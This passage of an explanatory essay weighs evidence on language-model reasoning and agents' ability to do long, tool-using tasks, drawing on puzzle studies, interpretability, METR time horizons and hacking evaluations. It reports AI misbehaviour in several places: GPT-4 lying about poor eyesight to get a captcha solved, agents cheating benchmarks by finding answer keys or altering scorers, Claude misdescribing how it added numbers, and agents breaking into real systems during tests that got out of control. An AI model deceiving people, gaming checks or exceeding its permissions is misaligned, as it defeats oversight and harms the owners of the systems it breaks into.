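The same month, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the experiments had measured something other than reasoning. (He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) His most damaging point is that the experiment included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted every answer to them as a failure. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs, so the zeros on those puzzles aren't evidence of how well the models reason. The failures with three pairs still count, because that puzzle has a solution.

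Lawsen also objects that the required answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, the full list for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, five times what the models could write, so no model could have passed at that size. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could also explain why the models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles. A model that stops early has still failed to do what the user asked, but it may have a method for solving the puzzle.

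Another possibility is that the models knew the method and occasionally slipped. Suppose a solver gets each move right with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others. The probability of a perfect solution is then

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1),

which is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and less than one in a hundred trillion for 15. The solver's score collapses although it uses the right method throughout. On this account it is no surprise that supplying the algorithm didn't help, because the solver already had it. The account doesn't fit everything, however. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, and a solver with a steady rate of slips has no reason to fail earlier on the larger puzzle.

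Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which let them show the method without writing out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This is strong evidence that the length of the answer mattered, but weaker evidence that the models had worked out the method. The puzzle is a standard exercise for beginners in programming, and a pattern-matcher could have copied one of the many solutions on the web.

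### What a tool changes

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) tested four models from DeepSeek and Qwen on the same puzzles, with five attempts at each size. The models listed the moves directly in one condition, wrote code and worked through it themselves in another, and wrote a program for a Python interpreter to run in a third. DeepSeek-R1's results on the Tower of Hanoi were as follows:

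| Method | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the moves | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Writes code and works through it | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Writes a program that Python runs | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With Python, all four models solved every size up to 13 disks, which takes 8,191 steps. The model only has to write a few correct lines, and ordinary software carries out the steps without error. The second row of the table shows that having the method as code made no difference when the model had to carry out the steps itself.

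Tools didn't help the models on every puzzle. In Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers in a row have to change places, every model failed at every size tested, with or without Python. With three checkers of each colour, the solution takes 15 moves and there are only 140 possible arrangements, so a program could try them all in an instant. Song and colleagues regard the puzzle as a hard problem that remains out of reach, but the failure must have come from the programs the models wrote or from how their answers were processed, because the solution is too short to be the obstacle. The River Crossing results deserve no weight. DeepSeek-R1 supposedly solved the puzzle with seven to 13 pairs, but those puzzles have no solution if the boat held three people, as in Apple's version.

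In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a different tool, which moved one disk per call and reported the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, but their performance still collapsed, and on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions and often repeated the same moves, although the full history was in the prompt. The result is preliminary, because Su and colleagues ran each test only once and didn't use the models' reasoning modes with the tool. Still, it looks like the behaviour of a system that continues a familiar sequence and can't recover after departing from it.

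These results differ because the tools do different parts of the work. Python executes the steps, which the models did unreliably. The disk-moving tool only does the bookkeeping, so the model still has to make all 255 decisions for eight disks. An agent with a general-purpose tool such as Python can therefore avoid some of its model's weaknesses if the model writes a suitable program.

Tools can improve a model's answers without improving its reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, while the models' written reasoning became shallower and grew less coherent as they called tools more often. That is a fault in mathematical work, but when assessing what an agent can do to a computer, the final result matters more than the quality of the explanation.

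### Languages nobody has written in

If a model depends on familiar sequences of words, it should fail when the correct answer looks like nothing in its training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested this with invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, a preprint of September 2026. They described the rules in English, gave no examples of correct output and ran each test 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3, the last with its reasoning mode on and off.

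In one test, GPT-4o received a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt called these pairs the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, they made up a median of 57% of the letter pairs in the model's stories. When the prompt included the same list but asked for an ordinary English story, the figure was 0.2%. A system that only repeated unusual material from its prompt would have used the pairs about equally often in both cases.

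The translation tests were harder. In one, the ending *-qw* marks the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, where the past tense ends in *-jx*. Copying the endings gives the wrong tenses, so a model has to track what each ending means in each language. The full task had about 15 such rules, and every model's output was closer to the right answer than random strings were.

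The hardest test had about 17 rules, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match, and sometimes matched it exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 scored 0.

The models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. The study is good evidence against the idea that models only reproduce which words tend to occur near each other, but that is narrower than the strong sense. Zimmerman and colleagues say that they have not demonstrated reasoning, and that one could describe everything in their study as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. The results count against people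 who use "stochastic parrot" to predict failures, but not against Bender, who means it only as a description.

The sharp fall on the hardest test also gives some support to the pattern-matcher argument. That test had only slightly more rules, but its symbols were much less familiar, and most of the models did very badly. The models can follow rules they haven't seen before, but much less reliably when the output looks strange.

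### Looking inside the network

Researchers can't always tell from a model's behaviour alone whether it uses a general method or relies on a large stock of examples. They can sometimes find out by examining the numbers the network computes on the way to its output.

In an early example, *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or even that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible first moves, the network still did almost as well on games that began that way. They could also read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change the colour of a disc, the network's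 predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

This intervention shows that the network used its internal representation of the board rather than merely containing one as a by-product. It is a direct counterexample to the claim that training on text-like sequences can't produce a model of a situation. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the network was trained only on Othello, so the experiment doesn't establish that a commercial model represents a kitchen or a company's computer network equally well.

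In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, they found activity that represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model still produced one token at a time, but it chose the early words partly to suit a later one. This is a simple kind of planning, far from what planning a burglary would require, but LeCun said in 2023 that language models could not plan.

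The findings about arithmetic are more ambiguous. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer, and another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying digits, the method taught in school, which it had not used. The part that handles last digits resembles a small memorised table that applies to a great many sums. A network can therefore build a fairly general procedure from memorised pieces, and asking whether it "really" calculates or only matches patterns leaves out this possibility.

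These studies show that some general mechanisms exist in large models, but not how much of a model's behaviour depends on them, which is a serious limitation. Lindsey and colleagues said their methods gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

### Research mathematics

Hard mathematics provides different evidence, because a new problem has no published answer to copy. Tier 4 is the most difficult part of FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and had then solved the only one that no AI system had solved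 before.

The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch corrected many errors in the collection between the two tests. OpenAI also helped pay for FrontierMath, so an equally good result on problems unconnected to the company would be more convincing. Even so, an improvement this large is hard to explain as better recall of published solutions.

AI has made much less progress on problems that nobody has solved. In a run with a fixed budget, it solved two of 68 open problems (3%) posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If AI were only matching patterns in the strong sense, we would expect it to solve none, unless the solutions were already in the literature. That is a real possibility, since some Erdős problems that a website listed as open already had solutions in little-known papers.

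Mathematics is also unusually favourable to these systems, because a program can check many answers and a system can easily try again. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is therefore reasonable, but it is a problem for the pattern-matcher argument. That argument was supposed to follow from how the models work, and a model predicts tokens in the same way whether it is writing a proof or a recipe.

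### Copies and mosaics in image generators

Researchers can compare an image generator's output directly with its training pictures. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues looked for copies in the output of Stable Diffusion, a popular generator. They picked the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in its training data and generated 500 new pictures from the caption of each. Among the 175 million generated pictures, they found near-identical copies of 109 training pictures, mostly ones that occurred at least 100 times in the data. For anyone whose photograph is among the 109, this is a serious breach of privacy. But the 109 are only about three in 10,000 of the pictures most likely to be copied, so copying can't be how the program usually works.

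*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) offers an explanation of how image generators make new pictures. A network that removed noise perfectly, by the standard of its training, could only reproduce its training pictures. The convolutional networks studied in the paper can't do this, because they process a small area at a time and don't use its exact position in the picture. Each area therefore comes to resemble a patch from some training picture, but different areas can match patches from different pictures, so the whole can be new. This also explains why generators produce hands with too many fingers, since each finger looks right by itself.

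They used this theory to calculate, without training anything, which picture a small network would produce from a given field of static. The calculation matched the real output with a median *r*² of about 0.9 or higher on several sets of simple pictures, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pattern matching in the strong sense is therefore nearly a complete description of what these networks do. The match was weaker, between 0.75 and 0.8, for a network with *attention*, a mechanism that relates distant parts of a picture to each other. Commercial generators use attention heavily and also respond to text, so the theory covers them only in part.

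Video generators may have learned more than this. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a still picture and an instruction, and had it generate what happened next. It could outline objects, simulate simple physical events and move a marker through a maze, though its developers had not specifically trained it for any of these tasks. Given ten attempts per maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes at least once, compared with 14% for the previous version, Veo 2.

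The researchers work for Google, and ten attempts is a generous allowance. A language model also rewrites the user's instruction before it reaches the video generator, so some of the ability may come from the language model. The improvement between versions is still interesting, because piecing together familiar patches wouldn't normally get a marker to the exit of a maze without crossing a wall.

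A generator that could only assemble patches could still cause most of the harms people fear from fake pictures, if the patches fitted together well.

### What remains of "only a pattern-matcher"

Every one of these systems is still a pattern-matcher in the weak sense, but that implies no limit on what it can do. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, argues that competence in a language consists of having learned how often words and constructions occur together, and that calling a model a pattern-matcher is therefore no criticism. That may be right about grammar, but it doesn't show whether a model can plan a route.

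In the strong sense, which says that models have no general procedures at all, the description is false as a general claim about language models. A few clear cases are enough to refute it. The Othello network represented the board internally, Claude chose a rhyme before writing the line, and Qwen3 sometimes translated perfectly into a newly invented language. The strong sense does seem to be true of particular systems, such as two of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and the small image generators that Kamb and Ganguli studied.

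The more modest claim that what models learn is often only partly general still holds, and they become less reliable as a problem gets longer or looks less like their training data. Kempt and Lavie (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* They think the parrot metaphor fitted earlier models but no longer fits those that work through a problem step by step and build on their own intermediate results. They call this reasoning real but brittle, because the models lack common sense and experience of the world. They also worry that people who think of models as parrots will underestimate the risks and see less need for regulation.

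The modest claim describes a model on its own and can mislead if we apply it to an agent. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, traces the slogan "just autocomplete" to a confusion between what developers train a model to do and how a finished system behaves once it has tools and gets results back. For example, DeepSeek-R1 failed in all five attempts to list the 511 moves that solve the nine-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it got them right every time when it could use Python.

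Brittleness can still limit an agent. Access to Python didn't help models solve Checker Jumping, and a model that gets stuck repeating moves in a disk puzzle may also get stuck halfway through a long job. But this limit depends on the task, the tools and the number of attempts, and it has shifted quickly as models have improved.

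## Can a text generator carry out long tasks with tools?

An agent on a long task has to notice when a step goes wrong and respond. Early language models received no information about what happened to the text they produced. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers connected models to tests, browsers and other tools, and found several ways to use the results.

### How models learned to use tools

In 2021 OpenAI trained a model called Codex on public code (its present programming agent has the same name). In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues gave the model 164 short programming problems, each with tests to check the program. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt. When it wrote 100 programs for each problem, at least one passed for 70.2% of the problems. The model never saw the test results, which were used only to identify the programs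 that worked.

WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 from the same year, did get results back. It wrote commands to search the web, follow a link or quote a passage, and the text of the page went into its next prompt. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained it on the actions of people using the same text browser. Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those people's 56% of the time.

ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) got a model to alternate between writing a line of reasoning and requesting an action, with only a few worked examples in the prompt. In one case, the model has to find out what besides the Apple Remote can control the program the remote was designed for. It looks up the remote and reads that the program was called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" fails and returns some similar titles, so the model writes that it should try "Front Row (software)", and that page says the keyboard's function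 keys also work. Since a model retains nothing between calls, the written reasoning also records what it is looking for.

Toolformer (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the prediction loss to decide where a tool was useful. The model inserted possible requests into ordinary text, and other software carried them out. The researchers then measured the model's loss on the words that followed, and kept a request only if

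min(loss with no request, loss with the request alone) − loss with the request and its result ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold. One of their sentences reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." A calculator request for 400/1400 just before the percentage returns 0.29. Suppose that the model gives "29" a probability of 0.05 without this result and 0.9 with it. The loss on that token falls from 3.0 to 0.1, so with a threshold of 1 the request stays. A request for today's date in the same place wouldn't help with the prediction, so the researchers would drop it. They then trained the model on the text with the surviving requests. Nobody had to mark the places where a tool was needed, but Toolformer couldn't pass one tool's result to another, which most long jobs require.

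The story of GPT-4 and the captcha makes the model sound more independent than it was. GPT-4 had no browser in the Alignment Research Center's test, so a researcher carried out the steps on the web. The researcher also suggested hiring someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. GPT-4 came up with the excuse about poor eyesight, which is good evidence about its skill at deception, but the episode does little to show that it could have done the whole job alone.

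### How METR measures the length of a task

The team that ran this test later became METR, a nonprofit whose *time horizon* is now the most widely quoted measure of what agents can do. It is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the person's working time, not the agent's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

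To find out how long a task is, METR pays people with relevant skills to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. It then runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

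*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and a larger *k* means that success falls faster as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's data file as giving Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes at 80%. A curve with a *k* of about 0.6 fits both values and gives the agent a 56% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

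Horizons have grown very quickly. For models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the table uses METR's figures as rounded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes (3.5 before rounding) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
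| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that AI's time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

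The general trend is much more certain than the recent figures. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours when Lee wrote in April, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few for it to fail. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the longest tasks in METR's original collection took people about 16 hours, and METR warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update adds longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates. Getting people to spend a week on a test is hard, so the work-week figure probably depends more on expert judgment than the earlier ones did.

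The results also depend on who is timed. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample was very small and biased toward its researchers' peers. METR says its contractors average about five years of experience and come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, so it thinks its times are probably longer than an expert who already knows the project would need. If every time is too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long by that factor, but the rate of doubling doesn't change.

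### Repairing software and operating a desktop

Other tests use real programming jobs. SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) consists of 2,294 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and the report, and succeeds if its changes pass the tests that came with the original fix. The best model in the original paper solved about 2%. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of 500 problems that people had checked.

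That rise overstates the improvement, partly because the two sets differ. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems in the Verified set that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could write correct repairs for all of these and still fail, but it would pass if it remembered the published repairs. Leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Scores much above 80% are therefore hard to interpret. But faulty tests mostly lower scores, so they can't explain the whole climb from a few percent.

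Agents are particularly well suited to jobs where an existing program determines what counts as correct. One large example is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. At every stage, one can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results, which is a more thorough check than most large office projects allow.

Operating a desktop used to be much harder for models than writing code. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, contains 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as spreadsheets and browsers. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model about 12%. METR later found that the length of tasks models could complete was growing exponentially in several fields besides software, though it differed greatly between fields. OpenAI now describes GPT-6 Astra as the world's best computer-use model. That is OpenAI's claim about its own product,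 but models no longer fail at nearly all computer-use tasks.

### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. In a 2023 talk, he supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, with no way back. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He thought that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

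The same formula applies to an agent if we count steps instead of tokens. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. If its tools let it catch and repair nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its chance of finishing rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If it can repair only half of its errors, the chance is 61%. Repair only postpones the decline, since the agent that repairs nine errors in ten is back to 37% at 1,000 steps. These figures are illustrative and assume that errors are independent.

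Good evidence suggests that models have become better at correcting their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. LeCun's formula leaves out the ability to adapt because it treats every error as final.

But an agent can repair an error only if it notices the error and can undo it. In the spreadsheet example, the comma in "1,250.00" stopped the program and produced an error message. If the model had added up the wrong column, the program would have run without an error message. Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong client. Witkin quotes METR's admission that very few of its tasks are "punishing", so METR's horizons probably overstate what agents can do where one mistake ruins the job.

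We can also check the assumption that errors are independent. If the number of steps in a task is proportional to the time a human needs for it, and every step carries the same risk, the success rate halves with each additional *h* of task length. The 50% horizon should then be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon. In the values Metavert quotes, it was about five times as long for GPT-5.2, six times for Claude Opus 4.5 and ten times for Claude Opus 4.6. The uncertainty is large, but all three models' success rates fell more slowly with task length than they would if the risk per step were constant.

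One likely reason is that agents fail on particular tasks rather than at random. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included its estimated horizon at the time of two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent lacks something that certain tasks need, as Codex apparently did with the problems it failed a hundred times.

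### What a 50% success rate is worth

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus objects to celebrating an agent that fails half the time. He argues that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it.

The 80% horizons support him. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from about 4.9 to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon only from about 49 to 70 minutes. Most of the progress was on tasks the older model usually failed, and much less was in dependability. The 80% figures also vary with the method. An earlier version of METR's calculation gave Claude Opus 4.5 almost the same 50% horizon but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported.

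Marcus would like figures for 95% or 99%. If we extend the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99%, we get a horizon of 19 seconds. That number is unreliable because it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve far from the 50% point. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Nobody has good evidence about how long a task an agent can complete almost every time.

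Reliability matters less when someone can check the result and try again. Five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But if tasks split into thirds, as they did for GPT-5, and the agent always completes one third, never completes another and has even odds on the last, five attempts raise its overall success rate only from 50% to 66%. Retrying therefore helps less than the simple calculation suggests, both for a company that wants a working program and for someone who intends harm.

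### Does the harness do the work?

Marcus also credits much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and harnesses, not to the models. The clearest example of how much a harness can matter is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules players must work out without instructions. On a single day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model sees.

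The lower figure is the better measure of how much a language model understands, because the foundation treats its standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies. Both figures are relevant to what an agent can do, because a harness is ordinary software, and anyone who can build or copy a good one gets its benefits.

The objection does affect how we should read trends. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model, with options including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so some of the growth in horizons comes from better harnesses. Companies' own figures can mix gains from models and harnesses even more. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor on Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, but this combines a more efficient model with an updated harness. Improvements to either models or harnesses could run out first, and we couldn't foresee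 this from a single combined number.

Marcus takes the contribution of symbolic tools as support for combining neural networks with traditional software, which he has long recommended. He may well be right, but that is no reassurance to people who, like Marcus himself, worry about what the combination can do.

### When an agent cheats

A benchmark score also depends on what counts as success. An agent may pass a test by finding the answer key or changing the scoring program. METR checks its runs for such cases using language models, keyword searches and manual review, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

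Those decisions can change the result a great deal. If an agent passes a task honestly in three runs, cheats in two and fails in one, counting the cheating as success gives a success rate of 83%, counting it as failure gives 50%, and discarding those two runs gives 75%. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended so much on how it treated cheating that METR didn't consider the figures robust.

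An employer should count a run in which the agent cheated as a failure, because the work didn't get done. For safety, it also matters that the agent was able to find a way around a restriction and used it without permission, and recording the run only as a failure would hide this.

### Work that no program can score

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, which most jobs lack. Lee points out that in a real workplace the task may be unclear, the goals may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

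The November update therefore included tasks that require judgment. In one, METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers to score, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning plausibly explains why models do better at coding, because a program can test code but nobody has a program that can score a research idea.

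Epoch AI found something similar when six models attempted real tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of general capability, so a high rank on that index doesn't guarantee acceptable work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best figures from inside a company. Between March and October, agents' estimated rate of success without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*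 also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

On these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's real research is probably around two or three hours, compared with about a work week in METR's tests. Part of this gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to a project. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an expert who knows the project well can sometimes do the same task in a tenth of the time. That could account for most of the gap, though presumably not all of it, because real tasks are also messier.

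Naam finds a larger gap at 80% success. He puts the horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. But the estimates he criticises are projections from a general index, not measurements, so the multiples are better evidence that the projections mislead than that METR's tests are wrong. And an agent whose success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly triples in seven months is improving quickly at real work.

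METR's *expenditure horizon* compares agents with people by finding the budget at which both produce equal improvements. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from an already highly tuned program. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, and above that budget people produced more improvement for the same money. METR regards the human cost as very uncertain, and newer models have appeared since.

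### More code but few extra releases

If agents could do long jobs as well as the benchmarks suggest, people who use them should get more done, but early evidence was discouraging. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. The trial used models from early 2025, so it is out of date as a measure of the technology, but it still gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

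A newer experiment suggests that better models save time on at least some tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and a computer can measure its goal, a shorter running time, exactly. METR also compared the two models only with each other, so we can't infer how either group would have done without AI.

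METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company, Anthropic, in a study described by Infobae's Spanish-language report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

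Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam cites a different explanation for the acceleration from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of it. METR says it is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but computing power is only one of those inputs. A doubling of the pace is also well below what the employees' impressions imply, and even that estimate comes from an index of tasks that are easy to verify.

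Outside the AI companies, AI has increased coding more than it has increased finished products. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. The first two figures could both be right if writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The total time would then fall to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. The 36% is chosen to fit and activity is not the same as speed, but deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it with users could easily make up the other 64%. In that case, even an agent that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only about 56% unless it also took over some of the other work.

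## Does what agents do in tests happen outside them?

Agents do better on benchmarks than in ordinary office work, so we might expect tests in dangerous fields to overstate what they can do in practice too. The best evidence on this comes from computer intrusion, because governments and companies have tested models at hacking for several years, and real intrusions leave logs from which the victim can often confirm what an intruder reached. In 2025 and 2026, agents broke into many real systems, some on criminals' orders and some during tests that got out of control.

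### A network without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network on which an attack takes 32 steps, from initial scouting to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

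In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in three. The rise is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that network before.

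AISI also estimates time horizons from a set of shorter hacking tasks, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. By May the tasks were too easy to measure the newest models. Six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI allowed it only a fairly small number of tokens each time.

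These results have an obvious weakness, which AISI points out itself. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm costs nothing. A simple calculation illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose that at each of the 32 steps, defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An agent that otherwise succeeds 60% of the time would then succeed with a probability of

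0.60 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12.

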